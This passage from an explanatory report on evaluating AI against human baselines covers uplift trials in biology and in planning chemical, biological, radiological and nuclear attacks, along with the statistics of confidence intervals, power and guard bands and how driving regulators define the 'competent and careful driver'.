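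The laboratory results were much less striking. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked at a laboratory bench. Five had ChatGPT o1 as well as the internet. The table compares their results with those of the two larger trials.

| Trial and outcome | Without AI | With AI |
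|---|---|---|
| **Zhang and colleagues** (57 novices, on a computer) | | |
| Accuracy across tasks | about 5% | over 17% |
| **Hong and colleagues** (153 novices, in a laboratory) | | |
| Passed all three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Passed the first core task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| **Romero-Severson and colleagues** (10 novices, in a laboratory) | | |
| Finished at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
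| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Final test confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

In the pilot, the AI group was ahead by two people on one outcome and by one person on the others. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the later results reflect help from both AI and people. Romero-Severson and colleagues present the study mainly as a source of observations and doubt that trials like it should be used to test hypotheses at all.

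Hong and colleagues' main result is ambiguous for a different reason. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group did slightly worse, with a success rate 0.79 times that of the group without AI, but the confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the AI could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

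The trial's evidence suggests a modest benefit from AI but doesn't establish one. The team pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that it chose after seeing the results. The estimated success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times as high with AI as without it, with a 95% probability, given the model's assumptions, that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62. For the core sequence, the estimated ratio was 1.32. AI users were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked, but this is weaker evidence than 21 independent successes would be, because anyone who fails to start a task misses all its later steps.

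Both larger trials offered o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better models do not explain the gap between the computer and laboratory results. Differences in how each team expressed its result do not fully explain it either. When Zhang and colleagues' result is converted into a ratio of success rates, its interval runs from about 2.4 to 5.3, which barely overlaps with the laboratory trial's interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

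Much of the difference probably comes from what the tasks require. A written problem requires only the right answer, but laboratory work also requires carrying it out, often with skills that are easier to learn by watching. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A chatbot may also have little information about the user's surroundings. When Romero-Severson and colleagues tried an earlier version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, it repeatedly told volunteers to press red buttons on machines that had none.

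Novices also struggle to notice bad advice. On one laboratory task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. AI users submitted their first requests sooner than the control group but asked for the right ones about as often. An expert might have caught the error and asked a better question. This is one reason a test written by specialists, in specialist language, can overstate how much a model helps a beginner.

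Another possible cause is that AI helps most with finding information. In one of Zhang and colleagues' longer tasks, both groups received the published paper that explained the method. The control group scored 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%, so the AI group did not have its usual advantage. This evidence is weak, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer. If the result holds, trials will measure less uplift when everyone receives the key documents than when participants have to search for them.

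Task difficulty also matters. Romero-Severson and colleagues want a task that almost nobody in the control group can complete, because there is little room for improvement if most people succeed without AI. Hong and colleagues had such a task, but almost nobody with AI could complete it either. They had expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. A larger pilot might have revealed the problem. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend another remedy, which is to divide the work into stages that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one. In the larger trial, participants who failed the first core task could not attempt the third.

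Hong and colleagues' trial is the more relevant of the two larger ones for a threshold about laboratory work. However, its upper limit of 2.62 applies to the models of mid-2025 and to novices with little practice using them, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. A developer releasing a much stronger model in late 2026 could use their design but should not rely on that limit.

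### Amazon's decision rule

Gupta and colleagues started with the decision that had to be made and designed a study to reach it. They tested whether a pre-release model gave non-experts *material uplift* in planning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Participants only wrote plans, and experts judged their quality.

The team invited more than 7,000 people, and over 2,000 registered. In three of the four domains, participants had to have taken at least one college-level course in a related subject without finishing a degree in it. The nuclear domain had no minimum and allowed at most two relevant courses. The lower limit excluded people who could not have acted on the model's advice. The upper limit excluded people who might manage without it, because company thresholds concern people who become capable only with a model's help. Gupta and colleagues add that including skilled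 people would inflate the measured effect. That seems wrong for a controlled trial, since skilled people would be in every group and would more likely shrink the difference because they need less help.

The study produced 527 usable submissions, according to the text, although the group sizes in the results table add up to 531. Participants worked in three groups:

- The *crossover group* planned without the model on the first day, then revised its plans with the model on the second.
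- The *control-only group* planned without the model and did not return.
- The *treatment-only group* planned with the model from the start and did not return.

This allows two comparisons. *Generative uplift* is the difference between plans written with the model and all the first-day plans written without it. *Revisionist uplift* is how much the crossover group's plans improved on the second day.

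Two technical experts and two experts on how attackers operate scored each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model. Facilitators had first removed phrases that would have given this away. If two scores differed by at least three points on an 11-point scale or 30 points on a percentage scale, another expert joined the scoring.

The paper gives inconsistent numbers for these experts. One passage lists 46 technical and 32 operational experts, a total of 78, while others give 67. The paper also says that the radiological and nuclear specialists, 11 in each domain, were largely the same people. Counting one set of 11 twice would explain the difference, though Gupta and colleagues do not say this.

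Under the main rule, the model provides material uplift if at least one measure of plan quality meets two conditions in both comparisons. The gain must equal at least 10% of the measure's scale, and it must be statistically significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests to limit false positives. Only the radiological domain met this rule. Gupta and colleagues describe that result mainly in terms of plans written from scratch, although the rule also required a gain in revised plans.

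Requiring both comparisons makes false alarms rarer. If the model had no effect and each comparison had a 1 in 20 chance of wrongly showing one, two independent comparisons would both do so 1 time in 400. These two are not independent, because both use the crossover group's first-day plans. If those plans happen to be weak, the model will look more helpful than it is in both comparisons. The real rate of joint false alarms is therefore between 1 in 400 and 1 in 20.

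The same requirement also makes missing a real effect more likely. Suppose the model does help and each comparison has an 80% chance of showing it. If the comparisons were independent, both would show it only 64% of the time, so the share of missed effects would rise from 20% to 36%. Requiring a minimum gain causes further misses. If a model's true effect is exactly 10% of the scale, the measured effect will fall below 10% by chance in about half of all studies. With two independent comparisons, at least one will fall below 10% about three times in four.

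A minimum gain defined as a share of the scale can also exclude large relative increases in small probabilities. If experts thought a plan's chance of success had risen from 2% to 11%, the nine-point gain would not count, even though the chance was more than five times as high, while a rise from 50% to 60% would count. Novices' plans normally have low chances of success, so many scores are likely to fall in the range where the rule is least sensitive to relative gains.

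The second comparison is also flawed, because nobody revised a plan without the model. The crossover group's improvement therefore includes the benefit of four more hours of work and a night's sleep. A fourth group that revised its plans using only the internet would fix this. If that group improved by one point and the crossover group by one and a half, only half a point would be attributable to the model. Without such a group, requiring generative uplift as well gives some protection against mistaking extra time for help from the model, which is probably the best argument for requiring both.

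But it is a weak argument for a misuse threshold, because an attacker needs only one way of using the model. Gupta and colleagues found that in at least one domain the two kinds of uplift went in opposite directions, and both changes were statistically significant. A model that greatly helps people start from scratch but makes finished plans worse would never meet the rule. A more cautious developer could take precautions when either comparison shows a gain, then run a better-controlled study to see whether the gain is real.

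To declare uplift overall, Gupta and colleagues required the results to meet three further criteria. Two of them did not distinguish between the domains, because every domain met both. Experts had to rate the model's instruction as expert-level in at least 10% of cases, and the share ranged from 19% to 69% across domains. At least 70% of plans had to involve technical instruction from the model, and in every domain at least 96% did.

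The last criterion compared the experts' estimates of success with records of past plots. For one of its two measures, the threshold was the share of recorded plots that had got that far: 55% for chemical plots (214 of 387) and 7% for radiological plots (3 of 42). The radiological plans averaged 23% and passed, while the chemical plans averaged 11% and failed. The radiological threshold is very uncertain because it is based on only three events, but its 95% confidence interval would reach only to about 19%, so the radiological plans would still pass. The chemical plans would also have passed under the radiological threshold, so these verdicts depend heavily on historical records that have nothing to do with the model.

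In response to the results, Amazon trained the model further on examples aimed at the problem, updated its content filter and repeated the test, which the model then passed. A rule that misses a third of real effects will sometimes clear a model that has not changed, so passing the retest is weaker evidence of safety than failing the first test was of danger. A retest with a larger sample, or one that required both comparisons to rule out a gain of 10%, would be more convincing.

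### Advice from practitioners and guideline writers

The trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Three of the 16 trials will probably remain unpublished for commercial or security reasons. The researchers approached 53 people and interviewed 16, only one of whom worked for an AI company, so their findings mostly reflect the experience of universities and independent institutes. RAND first released the work in March 2026 as a working paper, *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, in a series that does not require peer review.

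Some of the practitioners' proposals would improve the trials above. If developers kept old model versions available to researchers, a trial could use the same model throughout, and a later team could repeat it. Shared libraries of tasks would let researchers compare results across trials, though the tasks would have to be kept out of training data. In a staged release, a developer that plans to give half of its applicants early access could choose that half at random and use the rest as a control group, with little extra effort. This would suit studies of productivity better than studies of misuse, which no company should run on its customers.

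*Principles and Guidelines* offers 33 guidelines that together set stricter standards than most existing trials meet. Under one of them, researchers should claim a new AI effect only when the *p*-value is below 0.005, a tenth of the usual threshold, because early false positives can mislead later work in a young field. Zhang and colleagues' overall result would easily meet this threshold, but Hong and colleagues' result for the first core task would not, even among the people who attended nearly every session. The threshold suits scientific claims, but a developer that waited for such strong evidence before adding safeguards would miss more real dangers.

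Other guidelines address participants influencing one another. If participants share a classroom or an office, those with AI may pass on what they learn, so researchers should assign whole classes or teams to a condition. Hong and colleagues assigned individuals but kept the two groups in separate rooms. The guidelines also recommend recording participants' experience with AI and planning in advance any comparison between experienced and inexperienced users. This matters for thresholds about novices, because a biology novice can be an expert at using chatbots.

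The most immediately useful item may be a template for stating results, in which each claim names the people, the task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect with its confidence interval, the comparison group and the length of the study. The laboratory trial's result would read roughly: "Among adults with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, access to the leading models of mid-2025 changed the rate of completing three core tasks by a factor of 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62), compared with internet access without AI, over eight weeks." This wording is clumsy, but it would be hard to misread as proof that AI does or does not help novices.

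*Principles and Guidelines* acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following its advice produces better studies. Trials are also slow. Romero-Severson and colleagues estimate that a laboratory trial takes weeks to months and consider it impractical to run one for every new model. They suggest using a few large trials to identify exactly which steps AI helps people with, then building automated tests of those steps for later models. These tests would need occasional checking against a new trial, because the steps where beginners get stuck will change as models and their users improve.

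## Calculating whether the difference is real

In the invented example used earlier, ten experts averaged 39 out of 100 and a model scored 48. Ten other experts would have produced a different average, and the model would probably not score exactly 48 on a second run. Before acting on the nine-point lead, a company or regulator needs to know how much of it could be luck.

### Where the error comes from

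A comparison between a model and human experts has at least four sources of random error. The experts are a sample of their profession, and the questions are a sample of those the evaluators could have asked. Graders differ in how strictly they mark. The model's output is also partly random, so it can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this last error *prediction noise* and the error from the choice of questions *data noise*.

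Prediction noise is usually the easiest to reduce, since it only takes more runs. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by Princeton researchers, reports running each task five times and warns that a single run can badly over- or underestimate a system. But extra runs don't reduce other sources of error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of a test where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Running each question four times instead of once halves the *variance*, which is the square of the *standard error* (roughly, how far an estimate typically falls from the true value). No number of runs can remove more than two-thirds of the variance, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

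SecureBio's result for GPT-5.5 on the Virology Capabilities Test shows how large that remainder can be. The model scored 52.0%, with a margin of ±0.3 points that covers only variation between runs. For right-or-wrong questions, Miller gives the standard error of a score *s* on *n* questions as √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), which is 2.8 points for 322 questions, or somewhat less when averaged over ten runs. A claim about virology questions in general would therefore need a margin of up to ±5.5 points, about 18 times as wide.

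More questions can't make up for too few people. If a human baseline comes from only ten experts, adding questions can improve its reliability only up to a point. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit in tests of AI agents, where a model works through a *scaffold*, the software that connects it to its tools. The nine tests it studied most closely used only two or three scaffolds each. Because some models do better with one scaffold than another, even infinitely many extra tasks of the same kind would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

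An analyst can easily hide this ceiling by accident. If the invented test has 100 questions, the ten experts gave 1,000 answers between them. Treating these as 1,000 independent observations would give a standard error of 1.5 points for the expert average, about a third of the correct figure. Miller found a similar problem on a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, where allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error.

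### The interval around a nine-point lead

The correct figure comes from the spread between the experts. Their scores have a standard deviation of 15.4 points, and dividing this by the square root of ten gives a standard error of 4.9 for their average. Suppose the model's score has a standard error of 2 from variation between runs. Independent errors combine by adding their squares, so the standard error of the lead is

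√(4.9² + 2²) ≈ 5.3

With a large sample, a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate. With only ten experts, the standard deviation is also uncertain, and the usual correction (the *t*-distribution) raises the multiplier to about 2.2. The interval for the lead therefore runs from about −2 to 20 points, so the model could be slightly worse than the average expert or far better. The analyst who counted 1,000 answers would have got an interval of 4 to 14 and concluded that the model was better.

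Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 5 points would take about 95 experts, partly because of the error in the model's score. If extra runs reduced that error to almost nothing, 37 experts would be enough, and running the model again is nearly always cheaper than recruiting another 58 experts.

### This test, or others like it

The interval of −2 to 20 applies only to the 100 questions on the test. Most policies are about an ability, such as troubleshooting laboratory work, and the questions are only a sample of it. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, performance on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on all the questions that might have been in the set.

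The ten-expert comparison becomes less certain when its result has to apply to questions beyond the 100 tested. Suppose the model's advantage over the experts varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 40 points. Sampling 100 questions then adds a standard error of 4 points, and the interval widens to about −4.5 to 22.5 points.

Comparing the model and the experts question by question reduces the extra error from the choice of questions, because a question that is hard for everyone doesn't affect the difference between their scores. Miller shows that the reduction depends on how strongly the two sets of scores are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance from the choice of questions falls by half. (Miller's text gives a third, but his formula gives a half.) The reduction may be smaller when comparing a model with humans. NIST's *New Report*, an online overview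 of AI 800-3, describes only a weak relationship between question writers' difficulty labels and how hard the questions were for 22 language models.

Keller and colleagues recommend analysing results with a *generalized linear mixed model*, an equation that estimates several sources of variation at once. They applied it to language models, but a simple version for comparing an AI system with people could be

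log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bM* + *u* + *v*

Here *p* is the chance that a given test-taker gets a given question right, and the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds. *M* is 1 for the AI system and 0 for a person, so *b* is the system's advantage. The term *u* is how much better or worse a person is than the average person, and *v* is how easy the question is. The equation is "mixed" because it treats *a* and *b* as fixed numbers to estimate, and *u* and *v* as random draws from populations of people and questions.

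NIST's researchers tried the method on three well-known tests. Some pairs of language models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so whether one was "better" depended on which kind of accuracy the evaluator meant. The method also separated variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid, but they were more consistent on the table problems, where they tended to get the same questions right or wrong each time.

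The mixed model gave narrower intervals than simple averaging, but it relies on more assumptions, which can make a result look too certain. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a study in which 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of research papers. When the researchers averaged the results for each paper, the best-rated human reviewer was more often correct than GPT-5.2, with a *p*-value of 0.046. A mixed model of the individual review comments gave a *p*-value below 0.001, which the researchers attribute to the greater statistical power of using every comment. But their equation allows papers to differ only in their overall level. If the human reviewer's advantage also varies from paper to paper, some of the added certainty is unwarranted. The simple equation above has the same weakness, and an evaluator who wants to generalize should let *b* vary between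 questions.

Statistical assumptions matter more when samples are small. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a mixed-model method from the UK AI Security Institute for cases with fewer than 20 data points. The method stabilizes each estimate by using information from related ones. If ten experts took three similar biology tests, their results on two of them would inform the estimate for the third. This is sensible when the tests really are similar, but results from ten people provide little evidence of whether they are.

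### Better, worse or equivalent

An interval can support several claims. Each depends on a *margin*, which is the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The table applies a 5-point margin to the ten-expert interval.

| Claim about the model | Where the whole interval for its lead must lie | Does −2 to 20 support it? |
|---|---|---|
| It is better than the average expert (*superiority*) | Above 0 | No |
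| It is not worse by more than 5 points (*non-inferiority*) | Above −5 | Yes |
| It is worse by at least 5 points | Below −5 | No |
| It is equivalent to within 5 points | Between −5 and 5 | No |

A company that wants to sell the model as a substitute for an expert would naturally claim non-inferiority. A company that wants to release the model without safeguards, on the grounds that it is well short of expert level, has to show that it is worse than experts by at least the margin. Here the data support the first claim but not the second.

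They would also support the statement that "there was no significant difference between the model and the experts", but this means only that the interval includes zero, and it also includes a lead of 20 points. A small study is more likely than a large one to find no significant difference, so a developer who could rely on that finding would have an incentive to test as few people as possible. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, notes that a non-significant *p*-value is consistent both with equivalence and with a study too small to detect a difference. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) therefore uses a separate label, "no difference detected", for results that support none of these claims.

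Medical researchers have long handled this by fixing the margin in advance. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) describes CAP-IT, a trial of antibiotics for children with pneumonia. Its protocol counted a lower dose as non-inferior if the upper end of a 90% confidence interval for the difference was below 8 percentage points. Researchers often use a 90% interval because it matches a one-sided test at the 5% level. The difference was 0.1 points, with an interval of −3.8 to 3.9, so the lower dose passed. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial could not have passed a comparable test of safety, because its interval included more than a doubling of the success rate.

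Some AI evaluators now test directly for equivalence. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) uses a margin of 2 percentage points, the smallest difference its researchers thought could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. One scaffold changed safety scores by a statistically significant amount that was still within the margin. With enough data, even a difference too small to matter can be statistically significant. Across individual tests, only 4 of 12 comparisons showed equivalence.

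The margin and interval matter even when the measured difference is almost zero. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes a case study in which an AI and a person assess bids for a contract together. It concludes that they are no worse than two people because the rates of inconsistent decisions differed by only −0.2% over 200 synthetic cases. If about 10% of decisions were inconsistent in each arrangement (an invented rate), and the two sets of cases were independent, the interval around that difference would be about 6 percentage points either way. An interval that wide might be acceptable for some contracts but not for others.

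Luettgau and colleagues use a less strict rule in their comparison of methods, treating full overlap between two intervals as support for equivalence. This rule has the same flaw as relying on a non-significant difference, because two tiny studies will often produce wide intervals that overlap completely. Requiring the interval to fit inside a margin avoids this flaw, since a wide interval will not fit.

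### How many people a study needs

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) urged language researchers to calculate how large a sample they need (a power analysis) before collecting human ratings, and warned that they would probably need more raters and items than was usual. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, includes the sample-size calculation, the smallest detectable effect and the reason for the chosen significance level.

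With ten experts, the hypothetical study would have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of about 16 points, but only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a true lead of nine points.

Uplift trials with rare successes need far more people. Suppose 5% of novices succeed without AI, and a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 10%. The approximate number of people in each group is

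*n* = (*z* + 0.84)² × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*q* − *p*)²

where *p* is 0.05, *q* is 0.10 and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. The value of *z* is 1.96 for a test at the usual 5% significance level, which gives about 430 people per group. At the 0.5% level that *Principles and Guidelines* recommends for new AI effects, *z* is 2.81, and the number rises to about 730. Hong and colleagues' groups of 76 and 77 were roughly large enough to detect a rise from 20% to 40%, close to the one they had expected.

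If 20 novices try a task with the model and all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%. At that rate, each person has an 86% chance of failing, so the chance that all 20 fail is 0.86^20, or about 5%, the conventional limit for ruling a rate out. If a million people used the model for this task, a 14% success rate would mean 140,000 successes.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits this kind of calculation to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to safety tests. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 attempts without a success. Kaur, who works at a security company's research laboratory, argues that such results can be strong evidence against common harms but almost no evidence against very rare ones. The 20 failures are evidence of intermediate strength. They would happen 36% of the time if the true rate were 5%, and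 12% of the time if it were 10%. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should now consider 5% about three times as likely as 10%.

The calculation assumes the attempts are independent. If twenty novices in the same classroom share a mistaken idea, their attempts may provide little more evidence than one novice's attempt.

### When graders disagree

For work without an answer key, the graders are a further source of error. Suppose one grader's marks have a reliability of 0.5, meaning that half the variation in the marks reflects real differences in the work and half is the grader's own error. Averaging several graders leaves the real differences unchanged and lets some of the errors cancel. With four graders, the error variance falls to a quarter, so the real differences make up 1 part in 1.25 of the total, which is a reliability of 0.8. The general rule is the *Spearman–Brown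 formula*:

reliability of *k* graders = *kR* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*R*)

where *R* is the reliability of one grader. Two graders would reach 0.67 and eight would reach 0.89, so each extra grader adds less than the one before. The formula that Hardy and colleagues use for tasks and scaffolds has the same form.

The *R* in the formula differs from the share of cases on which graders agree. Graders in *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of office work, agreed 71% of the time. If they had only two possible verdicts and used each equally often, they would have agreed half the time by chance. The correlation between two graders would then be 0.42, and four graders together would have a reliability of about 0.74.

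Unreliable scores also distort thresholds based on the best performers. The top expert in the invented example scored 74, which is 35 points above the mean, but whoever comes top has probably had some luck. If the reliability of the scores is 0.5, the best estimate of that person's true level is half as far above the mean, at about 57. If it is 0.8, the estimate is 67. A threshold of 74 is therefore probably too high, and a model could match the best expert's true level without reaching it.

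Averaging works only if the graders make different mistakes. Four graders who all reward fluent prose will agree closely and still favour the model. The same applies to AI graders, which many evaluators use to save money. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, examined how results change with the choice of AI grader and the wording of its instructions. In his applications, standard errors that ignored these choices were 53–70% too small, so the correct intervals would be roughly two to three times as wide. As more answers were collected, the 95% intervals that ignored these choices contained the true value less often, because they narrowed around a figure that the grader had shifted. Running one AI grader four times with the same instructions is therefore no substitute for using four different graders.

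### Guard bands

Even a well-measured score can fall close to a threshold. Luettgau and colleagues imagine a policy that treats a score of 25% as dangerous and ask whether 24.9% is harmless and 25.1% risky. Manufacturers and inspectors face the same problem when they check whether a product is within legal limits. Their standard guide is JCGM 106, which the International Organization of Legal Metrology republished as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012).

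The guide distinguishes the *tolerance limit*, which applies to the true value, from the *acceptance limit*, which applies to the measured value. If the two are the same, an inspector who measures a value right at the limit has up to a 50% chance of making the wrong decision. Moving the acceptance limit away from the tolerance limit can reduce one kind of error, but it always makes the other kind more likely. The gap between the two limits is called a *guard band*.

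Whether the acceptance limit belongs on the lenient or the strict side of the legal limit depends on which claim needs proof. In one of the guide's examples, police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver has broken a speed limit of 100 km/h. Their radar has a standard uncertainty of 2%, so they issue a ticket only at a measured speed of about 107 km/h or more. A factory that has to prove its products are safe would instead set its limit on the strict side.

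Suppose a policy requires safeguards once a model outperforms the average expert. The measured expert mean is 39, and the standard error of the model's lead is 5.3. With so few experts, one-sided 95% confidence requires multiplying that standard error by about 1.8, which gives a guard band of 9.4 points. A developer who has to show that the model is below the threshold would therefore need a score under 29.6, and a regulator who has to show that it is above the threshold would need a score over 48.4. The model scored 48, so neither could show what the policy required of them.

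If the evidence doesn't settle whether the difference is real, the party with the burden of proof would lose, so a policy has to specify which party that is. JCGM 106 treats the choice of limits as a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences of each error. A policy can also provide for a third outcome. The second edition of Eurachem's guide for analytical laboratories added rules that allow conditional or inconclusive results, and an AI policy could require temporary safeguards and a larger study after such a result.

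With 95 experts and the same mean, the guard band would shrink to 4.2 points. A model would then be clearly below the threshold if it scored under 34.8 and clearly above it if it scored over 43.2. The larger sample alone would therefore be enough to put a score of 48 clearly above the threshold.

A margin is the largest true difference people are willing to ignore, whereas a guard band allows for error in measuring that difference. If the policy tolerated a lead of up to 5 points, the true limit would be 44, and with ten experts a developer would have to show a score under 34.6.

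Guard bands cover only the errors included in the uncertainty calculation. JCGM 106 assumes that the inspector has already corrected every known bias, which evaluators of AI systems often can't do. If poor prompts had lowered the model's score by ten points, it would have scored 58 with good ones, far above the threshold even with ten experts. Recruiting 85 more experts would not have revealed the problem with the prompts.

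## How vehicle and medical-device regulators use human comparisons

Regulators have more experience with human comparisons in two narrower fields, self-driving cars and software that helps clinicians read medical images. In both, they had to decide which people to compare the technology with and what to measure before a comparison could support an approval.

A carmaker seeking approval wants to show that its system is as good as people, whereas under a misuse threshold, an AI company may have to add safeguards if its model matches specialists at something dangerous. Underestimating human drivers may therefore let an unsafe car onto the road, while underestimating virologists may lead an AI company to add safeguards sooner than it needs to.

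### Which driver a car has to match

Section 2 of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the transport secretary to write principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make roads safer overall. The law firm CMS, in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), expects the full regime in the second half of 2027.

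The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (June 2026) sets out the government's draft principles. The review that led to the Act had offered three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and anything safer than the average driver. Respondents to that review agreed on little beyond the view that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general.

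The draft sets the standard at the careful and competent driver, which the Department regards as stricter than the average driver. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a car that only matched it could be noticeably worse than a sober, attentive driver.

According to the Department for Transport's summary of an earlier call for evidence, some respondents thought even the higher standard was too low. They said it implied that the government accepted the current number of deaths, and that machines which never get distracted should do better. Others doubted that the standard could be defined, because case law gives no absolute standard for careless driving.

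The Department responded to the second objection with ten draft principles describing driving behaviours, such as controlling the vehicle, anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. It rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, because early fleets will be too small to produce enough data and collision figures are available only after a vehicle is on the road. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete reference person, someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

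An advantage of assessing behaviour is that an examiner can check it before approval. The weakness is in inferring from good behaviour that a vehicle will rarely crash. An examiner can fairly safely assume that a human learner who handles one busy junction well can handle a similar one. Software can fail at the second junction because of a difference that no person would notice, and one respondent worried that automated vehicles might be consistently wrong in certain situations.

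### How the phrase became a reaction time

In UN Regulation 157, the regulator turned the same phrase into numbers. The regulation covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway and has been in force since January 2021, according to the United Nations treaty record (2020). The first version allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h. An amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h and added lane changes, according to *UN R157* (2022) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

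The regulation requires the system to avoid some collisions outright. In the 2021 text copied by Lexploria, one condition for this requirement when a car cuts in is that the car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. In situations the text does not specify, the system must do at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could.

An annex represents this driver with two mathematical models. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, describe how the first one responds to a cut-in:

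1. It ignores the other car until that car moves more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its own lane.
2. It takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
3. It brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away at current speeds.
4. Its braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to a constant 7.6 m/s², which is a hard stop.

A simulation can then identify the collisions this driver would have prevented. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h when another car cuts in ahead at a steady 70 km/h. The gap between them shrinks by 8.3 metres per second, which is 9.6 metres during the 1.15 seconds before braking starts, and by another 7 metres before the speeds match. The model driver avoids the crash only if the gap was more than about 16.5 metres when the other car began to stray. An automated system that hits the other car despite a gap larger than that has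 done worse than the benchmark.

The dividing line moves with the reaction time. Respondents to the British call for evidence said that courts treat 1.6 seconds as a reasonable time for a human driver to perceive a hazard and respond. Putting that figure into the example moves the line to about 20 metres. A crash with an initial gap of 18 metres would then count as unpreventable, although the regulation's driver would have avoided it. (The courts may start the clock at a different moment, so the two figures are only loosely comparable.)

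The second model driver is designed to anticipate danger. It uses *fuzzy logic*, which grades a danger between 0 and 1 instead of applying a fixed cut-off, and brakes in proportion to that grade. It slows at up to 4 m/s² when the situation is becoming unsafe and at up to 6 m/s² when a crash is close.

### Testing the model drivers against real ones

The regulation does not explain how its drafters chose the first model's values, though a document from Japan's car manufacturers' association gives some background. Olleja and colleagues found no published test of either model on real crashes or near-crashes, so they ran one.

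The researchers took recordings from a study of more than 3,000 American volunteers, who had driven for up to two years in cars fitted with cameras and radar. They and earlier researchers narrowed 685 dangerous cut-ins and similar events to 38 near-crashes with usable footage in which an undistracted driver had braked. For each near-crash, the team reconstructed both cars' movements, removed the real driver's braking and had a model driver take over when its own braking began, whether before or after the real driver had reacted.

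The first model generally braked later than the real drivers had and crashed in three of the 38 events, though the drivers had avoided a collision in all 38. The second braked much earlier than the drivers, perhaps because it reacted to small sideways movements that they ignored. Olleja and colleagues concluded that the first model does not represent a competent driver, as it is supposed to, and that the second is too careful.

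Some of the difference could come from how the events were selected, since a near-crash is a crash that somebody avoided. But only three of the original 685 events were crashes, so excluding them can't have improved the real drivers' results much. A more serious limitation is that the earlier researchers had excluded drivers who steered away from a hazard instead of braking. The models can only brake, so the regulation's driver can't steer away as most human drivers can.

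A model driver that reacts too slowly makes the benchmark lenient, because some crashes that people do prevent are counted as unpreventable. An overcautious model driver could cause a system to fail even if it drives as well as a good driver. The regulation lets assessors take guidance from either model, so they could find the same system acceptable under one and inadequate under the other.

### The global rules of 2026

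In June 2026, a UN forum adopted a newer regulation on fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), it requires vehicles to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must also have audited safety management, show that their test methods are credible, and monitor and report on how their vehicles perform in use.

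UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but a UN official gave the date as January 2027 in *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald. The British government also expected early 2027. The forum adopted identical rules under two treaties. Countries accept each other's approvals under the older treaty. The United States, China and Canada voted under the newer one, which has no mutual recognition.

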